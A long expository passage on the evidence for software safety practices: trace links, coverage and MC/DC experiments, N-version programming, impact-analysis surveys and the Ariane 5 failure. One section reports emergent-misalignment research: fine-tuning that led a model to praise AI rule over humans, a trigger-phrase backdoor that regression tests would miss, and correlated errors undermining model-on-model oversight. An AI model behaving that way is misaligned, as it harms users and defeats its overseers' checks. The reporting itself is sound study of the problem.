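Passing a few tests restores much of the lost confidence in the new version, because a version that always fails cannot pass even one. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before testing, the new version's worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11. It falls to 0.005 after ten failure-free tests and to 0.00104 after 1,000.

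More testing cannot bring the figure below 0.001, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that either version is better than that. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old version contains no faults, this limit disappears, and 10,000 failure-free tests reduce the figure to 0.000037.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the beliefs about the old version as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. The new version may have improved just enough to pass the tests without becoming very reliable. In one of their examples, the guaranteed figure after 100,000 failure-free tests is 0.000026, whereas reusing the old beliefs would give about 0.000009.

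Confidence in an improvement also depends on the reason for expecting it. Salako and colleagues compare a replacement built by better methods with an old system that gains an independent safety monitor. Better methods usually produce better systems, but this replacement may be unusually bad, or the old system unusually good. The old system with the monitor should fail dangerously only in situations where it would have done so without the monitor, so it should be no less safe than before, however good it was.

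Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the monitor's case "unconditional improvement". Without unconditional improvement, failure-free operation of the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. In one example, this happens after about 500 million failure-free demands, because the old version then looks so good that the new one is less likely to match it.

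The table below applies their formula to an invented example. The new version must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and its developers were aiming for once in 10,000. Without the old version's record, the assessor is 50% confident that they met that aim. The other columns assume that the old version has an extremely long failure-free record, and they show two levels of confidence in unconditional improvement.

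| Failure-free tests of the new version | No usable old record | Old record, 60% confidence in the change | Old record, 90% confidence in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 96% | 99% |

The percentages are the guaranteed confidence that the new version meets its requirement. Before the new version is tested, even a perfect record for the old version cannot raise this confidence above the assessor's confidence in the change. The old record helps most right after the change and less as test results accumulate.

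Change impact analysis could help justify the assessor's confidence, as could statistics on how often similar fixes have made matters worse. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on this confidence, and they chose the values in their examples arbitrarily. The method also requires a reason to believe that the change did not reduce safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change made to improve an autonomous vehicle's performance does not necessarily make it safer, and they leave such changes to future work.

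## What controlled experiments show

The calculations in the last section require figures that assessors usually have to guess, such as the probability that a set of tests will catch a fault or that two programmers will make the same mistake. Researchers have measured some of these figures in controlled experiments, varying one thing, such as whether developers have trace links, and keeping everything else as similar as they can.

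### Trace links and the people who use them

Standards required trace links for years before anyone measured whether they help developers. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015) reports a trial with 71 participants, run by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, who knew of no published evaluation. Participants worked on two existing Java programs, the project planner GanttProject and the medical records system iTrust. The tasks came from real bug reports and changed specifications, and trace links were available for half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the result depended more on finding what to change than on programming skill.

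itemis' *Benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, a software vendor's account of the trial, gives the detailed results for 461 attempts. With links, participants took 678 seconds on average and got 74% of the tasks right. Without links, they took 889 seconds and got 50% right. Mäder (2015), in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, sums this up as 24% faster work and 50% more correct solutions.

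This is a large effect, but the participants were given the links and did not have to create or maintain them. They also had a tool that opened the linked file and highlighted the relevant code, and some of the benefit may have come from the highlighting. Several participants found links confusing and asked for comments explaining them, as auditors had asked of Verocel.

The trial measured how well links help people find existing code. It did not test whether links help people notice what is missing, such as the test for LLR-22, though DO-178C also uses them for that.

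### Checking links that a tool proposes

Creating links by hand is slow, so researchers have spent decades building tools that propose them. They judge the tools by precision, the share of proposed links that are right, and recall, the share of the true links that the tool finds. If a project has 20 true links and a tool proposes 30 links, 15 of them right, its precision is 50% and its recall 75%.

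Many researchers prioritize recall, assuming that a person will delete the false links afterwards. In a safety project, a false link can hide a missing test as well as waste the reviewer's time. If a tool wrongly links LLR-22 to test TC-41, it fills the empty cell in the trace matrix that was the auditor's only sign that nobody has tested for a lost signal.

*On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues) examined how well people correct proposed links. The researchers gave 84 students the 32 requirements and 17 system tests of a small code formatter, and a matrix of proposed links whose precision and recall the researchers had set in advance. The students had about an hour to correct the matrix. The researchers' answer key contained 23 links.

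| Starting matrix | Students | Change in precision (points) | Change in recall (points) | Final precision | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38 | +34 | 64% | 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | 53% | 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | 61% | 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2 | −7 | 73% | 64% |

The students who started with the best matrices made them slightly worse on average. This is partly unavoidable, because a good matrix has more room to get worse than to get better, but that does not explain why average recall ended between 53% and 65% in every group. No student found all the true links, although each link was found by at least one student. Experience with tracing or software engineering made no measurable difference. The 14 students who reported putting the most effort into checking the proposed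 links did worst, losing 24 points of recall on average because they rejected so many true ones.

Language models can now propose the links. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) gave eight models pairs of documents and asked whether the second fulfilled the first. On a set of aerospace requirements and design elements, the best result without worked examples was a precision of 46% and a recall of 67%. With two well-chosen examples in the prompt, another model reached a recall of 82%, but at lower precision. The test was small. The reported recall figures fit a set of only 18 true links, so finding one more would raise recall by almost six points. All eight models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better.

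Alturayeif and colleagues suggest that human analysts review the candidate links. Dekhtyar's students did this badly, so a team that adopts the arrangement should measure how well its own reviewers do.

Models can also check links that already exist. *TVR* (2025) tested this on automotive requirements, using models available to an industrial partner. One of them, Mistral Large, rejected nearly every link. It accepted only 0.73% of the valid links and none of the invalid ones, and fewer than 10% of its rejections were correct. The study concluded that plain prompts were not good enough, and its own method gives the model retrieved material to work from.

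The way people write requirements also affects these tools. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, looked for 28 types of defect in 189 descriptions of what two programs should do, then ran five link-finding tools on them. Sentences that did not begin with a noun phrase, and so often failed to name who was acting, made the tools less accurate. Implementation details improved accuracy because they brought the wording closer to the code. Reviewers normally ask authors to remove such details from high-level requirements, so following this advice may make automatic tracing less accurate.

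Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain outside a laboratory. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested models on discussions and issues from real software projects and reported precision among the top five suggestions, but not recall, because nobody had a complete list of the true links. The brake team could likewise count the false links its reviewers caught, but it could not count the missing ones without the complete matrix it was using the tool to build.

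### Coverage and the faults that tests find

Experiments on coverage need programs with known faults. Researchers usually create these by making hundreds of copies of a correct program and introducing one small change into each, such as replacing "and" with "or". The faulty copies are called mutants. A set of tests is effective if many of the mutants fail at least one of its tests.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 sets of tests at random from the existing tests of five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. Sets with higher coverage caught more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness fell to low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple ones. The researchers concluded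 that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a quality target.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath and colleagues studied many open-source projects and their own tests, and found that statement coverage predicted the detection of mutants better than branch or path coverage did. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argued in 2020 that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, and the extra tests are part of how higher coverage helps detect faults.

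Neither side's results transfer easily to aircraft software. Randomly selected tests from ordinary open-source projects leave much of the code unexecuted, whereas a DO-178C team has to account for every line its tests miss.

Gay, Staats and colleagues came closer to aviation practice in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. They used four avionics systems from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump, and created up to 250 mutants of each. They used a tool to generate tests to achieve MC/DC, the coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A. They compared these with random tests of the same total length, checking only the system's outputs, as most testers would.

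| System | Mutants caught by tests generated for MC/DC | Mutants caught by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

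On the first cockpit display, the generated tests achieved 100% MC/DC but missed more than 80% of the mutants. Random tests did better than the generated tests on all four avionics systems. They did badly on the docking model and the pump, where much of the behaviour appears only after specific input sequences that random tests seldom produce.

Gay and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to masking, which occurs when something else in the program stops an error from affecting the output. In the brake software, a tool could achieve MC/DC on the code that combines the two weight sensors without pressing the pedals or turning on the autobrake. The software would then command no pressure whatever that code computed, so the tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Someone testing the requirement on when the brakes may come on would have pressed the pedals,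 which could have exposed the error.

When the researchers also compared every internal variable with its correct value, the generated tests for the first cockpit display caught 88.6% of the mutants instead of 18.6%. Working out that many expected values is rarely practical for testers. Observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion, requires each condition's effect to reach something that the tester checks. Tests generated for it caught 90.5% of the mutants on the same system by checking only the outputs, but such tests are harder to generate and take more resources.

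One result reversed on a version of the infusion pump that contained real faults. On the pump manager, tests generated for MC/DC had caught nearly three times as many mutants as random tests. With the real faults, only 1.8% of the generated tests failed, against 27.3% of the random ones. The generated tests were only a step or two long, too short for some faults to reach the output. Most of the real faults were also omissions, such as a feature the developers had forgotten, and tests derived from the code tend to miss those.

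These results support DO-178C's rule that tests come from requirements and that coverage only shows where those tests are incomplete. Gay and colleagues found some direct benefit from using coverage in that way. They generated random tests, then kept a subset that preserved the coverage. On the avionics systems, this subset usually caught slightly more mutants than other random tests of equal length, with a gain of up to 13%. They also cite Dupuy and Leveson, who found that adding MC/DC to tests of a program's functions improved the tests.

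The support is indirect because Gay and colleagues compared generated tests with random ones, not with tests that people had written from requirements. They also warn that using coverage in the right order depends on the tester's honesty. An auditor looking at a complete test set with full coverage cannot easily tell whether someone wrote the tests from the requirements or had a tool generate them from the code.

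### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system acts on the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

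Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their published counts can also be used to calculate how much voting would have helped. A single version picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If three randomly picked versions had voted, two or more of them would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, making failures 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, that figure would have been about one in a million, making failures more than 600 times rarer. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore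 have overstated the benefit of voting more than thirtyfold.

The programs could fail on the same inputs even when the programmers had not copied from each other. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to individual faults. For example, some programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically valid but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Other joint failures came from different faults that affected the same difficult inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent joint failures.

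Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating what they had done. The experiment is enough to show that a team cannot simply assume versions will fail independently, though one experiment on one problem cannot show how strongly failures will coincide elsewhere.

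The experiment studied programs rather than reviewers, but its result probably also applies to the independence that DO-178C requires, because a tester from another department would find the angles just as hard to compare.

Interest in N-version programming is returning because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many programs from one specification. Whether this improves reliability depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

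In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing both the coder and the checker with better models may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

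Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so their figure partly reflects the questions. But the problem remains for a developer who needs a second model to catch the first one's errors, because tempting mistakes are the kind both models will make.

Goel and colleagues studied models as judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities the models assign to each option. They found that models give higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A model that judges its own output is the extreme case, because the maker and the checker have exactly the same weaknesses.

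### How far a change reaches

Change impact analysis requires someone to identify everything that a change affects. *The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Change Impact Analysis* (Javed and Zdun, 2014) reports two experiments that measured how well people do this. The researchers gave 107 students the documentation and source code of a large program that connects other business software. The students had 90 minutes to list the components and code classes that seven changes would affect, such as a change to how the program intercepts messages. Half of the students, chosen at random, also received trace links between the architecture and the code. The graders did not know which students had the links.

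| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: affected items found | 39% | 63% |
| Experiment 1: listed items that were right | 54% | 69% |
| Experiment 2: affected items found | 29% | 59% |
| Experiment 2: listed items that were right | 33% | 64% |

The links helped a great deal, especially in the second experiment, which used the larger program. Some of the improvement may come from the form of the task, because the links listed each component's classes and the expected answers were also lists of classes and components. Even with links, students missed about 40% of the affected items. If the brake team did no better, it could easily list the anti-skid filter and overlook the lock detector.

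Tools like the Ada one described earlier can choose regression tests without such a list, by repeating every test that ran the changed code. They will select the lock detector's tests if those tests feed in raw wheel speeds, which pass through the filter. They will leave out any tests that feed simulated, already filtered speeds straight into the detector, because those tests never run the filter.

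The method helps much less with a language model. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on extra data, usually alters weights that the model uses in every answer. Compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, does the same. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, changes the input to every answer. In each case, a rule that selects every test affected by the change will select all the tests.

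Running all the old tests may not be enough either, because the change can alter behaviour that nobody thought to test. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by praising AI rule over humans. When the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect largely disappeared, even though the code was the same. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a regression test without that phrase would have missed the problem.

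Later experiments produced the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity towards honesty as it ran. In the stronger case, its honesty score rose to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. A team that repeated only the honesty test after this repair would have concluded that the model was better than before fine-tuning.

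Predicting which behaviours fine-tuning will shift would amount to an impact analysis for models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs that this may be possible. The damage from narrow fine-tuning varied from question to question, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The prediction is still far too weak to justify skipping a test. None of the different training schedules they tried left the model better aligned while fitting the narrow data equally well.

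Adding a single word to a prompt can also help one model and badly hurt another. Alturayeif and colleagues added the word "directly" to a prompt that asked whether a design element fulfils a requirement. For GPT-4o-mini, precision rose from 38% to 49% and recall stayed at 56%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B rejected almost every pair when its prompt contained the word, and found only 6% of the true links. It found 39% with a prompt that omitted the word. The two Llama prompts also differed in other wording, but the researchers attribute the difference in results to "directly". Evidence that a prompt change is safe therefore applies only to the model used in the test.

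### Students, small programs and seeded faults

Most participants in these experiments were students. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, reports that students take part in the vast majority of controlled experiments on software, mainly because they are cheap and available. Professionals would not necessarily have done better. In *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025), students fixed more bugs than professionals did, though the researchers treat this result as a reason for further study and not as a settled answer. Readers therefore can't correct the students' scores by adding a fixed amount for experience.

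The material used in these experiments may be a bigger problem than the participants. *Industrial comparability of student artifacts in traceability recovery research* reports that about half of roughly a hundred studies on recovering trace links used documents or code produced by students. Most of the researchers who responded to its survey considered such material only partly representative of industrial work. Dekhtyar's students had 32 requirements to trace, while Becker and colleagues produced 198 for one braking system.

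Experiments with seeded faults are easy to score, but the infusion pump case shows that they can favor the wrong method. A mutant is a small mistake in existing code, but the faults that survive in certified software are more likely to be missing or mistaken requirements, because the code has already passed many checks against its requirements.

None of these experiments measured accidents, or could have. Knight and Leveson's program versions also failed far more often than aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Once reviewers and testers have removed the easy faults, a larger share of the remaining ones may lie in difficult cases that several people get wrong. If so, a second checker would be worth less on well-tested brake software than their experiment suggests. The experiments were also short. Mäder and Egyed's participants spent minutes on each task, with trace links already prepared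 for them, while an airliner's software may stay in service for decades, after the people who wrote its trace matrix have left.

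## What project records and surveys show

Because experiments test one practice at a time, project records are a better place to look for whether applying a whole standard makes products safer. Companies have applied such standards for decades, but Graydon and Holloway conclude in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean. They regard relying on an untested standard as an experiment in which developers build the software first and find out later whether it is safe. That experiment is unlikely to produce a clear answer unless someone decides beforehand which data to collect.

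### What it would mean for a standard to work

Graydon and Holloway's paper grew out of a workshop held in May 2014, whose participants gave four accounts of how a standard might work:

- Meeting it leaves only a small and known amount of doubt about the software.
- It makes particular mistakes rarer or easier to catch.
- It teaches developers good practice, or keeps incompetent companies out of the market.
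- It gives certifiers the power to demand a better design or block an unsafe one.

These accounts require different evidence. If a certifier threatens to withhold approval and the brake team replaces a dangerous design as a result, the standard has worked by giving the certifier power, even if its objectives are vague. An industry that copied the objectives but had no certifiers would not get this benefit.

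Graydon and Holloway outline several possible studies. Researchers could compare the faults found after release in software built to different standards, but one company may log every defect while another logs only those found after unit testing. They could run experiments on single techniques, although a technique's value may depend on what else the team does. They could also ask assessors how they interpret a particular objective, which would expose a weakness if the answers varied widely but would not prove that the standard works if they agreed. Companies are reluctant to release the necessary data, so Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker collect and anonymise it.

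Failures in service would be the most direct measure of whether a standard works, but they are too rare. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) therefore proposes testing a theory of why standards work. In this theory, meeting a standard gives an assessor some confidence that the software has no faults, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction of how long the software will run without failing.

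### Why aviation's record does not settle the matter

Airliner software has a good safety record, but almost all its makers have used DO-178C or an earlier edition, so there is no comparable fleet built without the standard. The developers' care might explain both their compliance with DO-178C and the safety of their software. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

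Graydon and Holloway add that nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety. Measuring it would be difficult because projects have used several editions, and stories about lenient assessors suggest that the same objective can require different amounts of work.

Even if the record is due to the standard, a team that complied in an unusual way might not match it. Most teams follow a similar process of layered requirements, reviews of each layer and tests at several levels, and the record may depend on that process. The record also comes from older systems, and Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard might work less well for software that is more complex, more networked or more autonomous.

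### Trace links and defects in open-source projects

Open-source developers can record as many or as few trace links as they like, so their projects allow a comparison that aviation does not. After the laboratory trial in which trace links helped people fix bugs, Patrick Mäder and Patrick Rempel looked for the same effect in medium to large open-source projects. They measured how well each component's links would support a given development activity and compared the result with the component's number of defects. Mäder reports that traceability had a statistically significant effect on a component's defect rate, but the summary does not give the size of the effect.

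"Effect" is a strong word for a study of this kind, as is "impact" in the subtitle of Rempel and Mäder (2017), *Preventing Defects*, because nobody assigned links to some components and withheld them from others. A careful programmer may record more links and also make fewer mistakes. A simple component is easier to trace and has fewer places where a bug could occur. A popular component has more users to report bugs. Researchers can adjust for component size or age, but they have no direct measure of a programmer's care.

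The links are also an imperfect measure. According to *Traceability in the Wild* (2018), researchers infer a project's wider network of links from those between commits (saved changes to the code) and issues (bug reports or requests). Developers often leave these links out, and the paper describes a program, trained on six projects, that suggests the missing ones. If researchers also use such links to assign defects to components, missing links will hide some of the defects. Badly traced components will then appear to have fewer defects than they do, and the true association could be stronger than the measured one.

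It is unclear whether the result applies to links that a team creates because a standard requires them. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, says that projects rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought. If the brake team fills in its trace matrix a week before the audit, the links cannot have helped the programmers avoid mistakes while writing the code. The links may still expose a missing test and may help the next team that changes the software.

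### Trace links submitted to a regulator

Medical device makers in the United States send trace information to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten of these submissions and found nine widespread problems. According to Rempel's summary, every manufacturer had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole paths, such as, perhaps, the one from hazards to requirements. Others had missing or redundant links, or links at the wrong level of detail, which made it hard to see why a link was there. A brake team would be linking at the wrong level of detail if it linked LLR-22 to a 200-page design document without naming the relevant paragraph.

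The manufacturers knew that a regulator would read these documents, so they had good reason to present their best work. But ten submissions are too few to show how common each problem is, and the FDA's guidance differs from DO-178C. A manufacturer may also keep better records than it submits. The researchers did not compare the devices' safety records, so their results do not show that the devices with the worst links put patients at greater risk.

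A seminar report from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes a significant gap between the traceability that guidelines prescribe and what manufacturers deliver. It also distinguishes between regulators' direct use of trace links, to check whether a team has dealt with a particular hazard, and their indirect use, as a sign of good practice. The FDA submissions are a reason to doubt the indirect use, because if nearly every manufacturer submits defective links, a regulator can learn little from their presence about how well a team worked.

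Unregulated companies have similar trouble. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how missing links between requirements and tests hindered a project at a large telecommunications company.

### Level A code and Level B code

Participants at the 2014 workshop proposed finding out whether standards work better at their stricter levels. Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) had already provided a rough comparison. It describes the results of independent static analysis, which examines code without running it, that the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned or used to assess software in military aircraft. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and included flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes. Others have since linked the figures to the C-130J Hercules, a military transport.

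The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between software developed to DO-178B Level A and Level B. German concludes that even extensive testing, including the MC/DC testing required at Level A, does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

The extra work at Level A may still be useful. German does not give the number of programs or anomalies at each level, so the comparison may have been too small to detect a useful difference. Level A functions may also be harder to program, so an equal anomaly rate could reflect better checking. Only about 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications, so Level A software could have had half as many dangerous anomalies as Level B software without visibly changing the total.

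The choice of programming language could have hidden a difference too, because anomaly rates varied enormously between languages:

| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 |
| Pascal | 50 |
| Ada | 25 |
| PLM | 20 |
| Lucol | 12.5 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 |

At the average rate for Ada, 500,000 lines of code would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them with safety implications. The same amount of SPARK would contain 2,000 anomalies, about 20 of them with safety implications. The languages may not explain all of the difference, since a company that chooses SPARK probably takes unusual care in other ways.

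German also reports "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels. Trace links and coverage analysis should have exposed it, so some teams may have done these checks badly. But the analysts may have counted legitimately deactivated code as dead code; the article does not distinguish the two.

The same work offers some support for independent checking. Independent walkthroughs, in which people read through the code, were the most effective technique and found about 60% of the detected anomalies. Their share of all the anomalies present must have been lower, since some would have gone undetected.

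### How engineers work out what a change affects

A survey can show how engineers work, but their opinions of a technique may be wrong. For example, many engineers could believe that MC/DC catches serious faults even if it does not.

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) is the largest survey of change impact analysis in safety-critical work. It covers 97 people who had provided, checked or requested safety evidence. They came from 16 industries, with the largest group from aerospace, and had worked in 28 countries. They mentioned DO-178 more than any other standard.

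Most impact analysis took place before a product was finished. About half of the respondents had done it for changes to a new system during development in most or all of their projects, while only 23% had done it that often during maintenance. Respondents also reported which kinds of document or result had triggered an analysis and how much tools helped. A "fully manual" analysis meant, for example, reading documents and asking colleagues.

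| What changed | Triggered an analysis in most or all projects | Analysis was fully manual |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 62% | 40% |
| Source code | 54% | 32% |
| Safety analysis results | 54% | 41% |
| Test cases | 52% | 39% |
| Safety cases | 40% | 56% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 36% | 68% |

Engineers had the least help with assumptions and operating conditions. In the air data computer case, these changed but the code did not, so a tool that compares code versions would have found no difference.

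Another worrying result is that 29% of respondents said changes to other documents had affected the safety case in few projects or none. A safety case refers to many other documents, so changes to them should often affect it. De la Vara and colleagues suspect that many practitioners fail to keep their safety cases up to date. However, teams may have written the safety case late, after the other documents had settled, or the changes may not have mattered to the argument. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

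Respondents also said how often they faced particular difficulties:

| Difficulty | In most or all projects |
|---|---|
| Tools give too little support | 50% |
| Hard to estimate the effort a change needs | 47% |
| Too many items to trace | 41% |
| Links too coarse to show the consequences | 38% |
| Too few links to show the consequences | 37% |
| Hard to determine the effect on safety | 33% |
| No systematic process | 31% |
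| Assessors not confident that the team managed the change properly | 20% |
| Links too detailed | 16% |

People with more experience reported these difficulties almost as often as beginners. De la Vara and colleagues infer that experience rarely removes the difficulties, and that results from experiments with students may therefore apply to professionals more than critics assume. Alternatively, experienced engineers may get harder projects or notice problems that beginners miss.

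Some of the written comments described problems that no tool could fix, such as tight deadlines, a shortage of competent staff and managers who did not understand the risks. One respondent complained about links without explanations, as participants in Mäder's trial had. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether a change has undermined the reason for the link.

The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, and could not estimate how many eligible people had ignored the invitation. People who found impact analysis frustrating may have been more willing to answer. The answers date from the winter of 2013–14, before engineers had language models, so the share of manual work may be quite different now.

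An earlier survey by Nair and colleagues, with 52 respondents, covered safety evidence more generally. Most respondents checked by hand whether their evidence was complete, and many relied on checklists and expert judgment to decide whether it was good enough. Researchers had put considerable effort into techniques that industry hardly used.

Security evidence has had less attention. For *Managing Security Evidence* (2024), Mohamad and colleagues interviewed people at six companies that have to meet security standards or regulations. Mohamad and colleagues describe safety as considerably more mature, particularly in its standards. They think security teams can learn from safety teams, but stress that security also has to deal with malicious actors. If a change opens a network port on the brake computer, for instance, an analyst has to ask what an attacker could do with the port, as well as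 which functions normally use it.

### Using past analyses to find affected items

Few of the impact analysis tools that researchers have proposed have been tried in industry. One exception is ImpRec, which Borg, Wnuk and colleagues studied at a process automation company (*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, 2016). When engineers there dealt with a reported problem, they attached a record of what the change would affect. According to the tool's documentation, *Recommendation System for Change Impact Analysis*, the researchers used more than ten years of these records to build a network connecting problem reports to the items they had affected. ImpRec combines this network with text search to suggest items for an engineer to consider.

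This could help with documents and tests that a code analysis tool would miss. But the suggestions depend on how thorough earlier engineers were. If the brake team had changed its anti-skid filter five times and never listed the lock detector as affected, ImpRec would be unlikely to suggest it the sixth time. Testing ImpRec against the old records could hide this weakness, because a suggestion that matched an incomplete record would count as correct.

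In an earlier pilot study, *Findability through Traceability*, Borg (2012) argued that companies should treat tools that propose trace links as an investment in making information easier to find. This aim is modest but fits the work. Borg, Alégroth and Runeson (2017) explain in *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* that engineers on large projects have to search databases of source code, requirements, design descriptions and test specifications. An engineer who finds the right document still has to decide whether the change affects it.

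### What the checking costs

German puts the average cost of independent static analysis after development at less than $13 million per military aircraft type, or under 0.4% of the aircraft's total development cost. The analysis covered about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, at less than $26 a line. Formal verification, which proves that code matches a mathematical specification, was much slower, at about five lines per person per day. At that rate, 500,000 lines would have taken 100,000 person-days. German expected analysis to cost less during development than afterwards.

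These figures are more than twenty years old and cover only the added analysis, not the cost of meeting DO-178B. They are also not broken down by software level, so they cannot show how much more a company pays for Level A than for Level B.

The cost of checking can also affect which changes a company makes. Rempel describes the "Big Freeze", in which certification takes so much money and effort that companies find it hard to change a product afterwards. A company might then put off a small correction to its brake software because repeating the verification would cost far more than the correction. Any comparison of defect rates would have to account for such delays, because the cost of recertifying to the standard can be part of the reason a fault stays in service for years.

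## What accident and incident investigations show

Crashes rarely stay private, even though companies can withhold their defect data. After a serious accident, investigators recover the computers, read the code and the project's records, and try to determine which check should have caught the fault. They can reconstruct a single failure in much more detail than any survey could.

Accident and incident investigations are poor evidence of how often checks fail, because a fault that a reviewer catches causes no accident to investigate. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), on the loss of a European rocket, reviewers on a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which followed two crashes, reports a recent worldwide rate of one fatal airliner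 crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

This section covers only cases where something went wrong, and most of them involve an assumption that nobody had checked properly. Successful projects may also rest on unchecked assumptions that happened to be true, but accident investigations don't cover those projects. Hindsight can also make a missing check look more obvious to investigators than it was at the time.

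### Ariane 5: old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The fault was in the software of its inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's position and orientation. The project had reused this software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This meant that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

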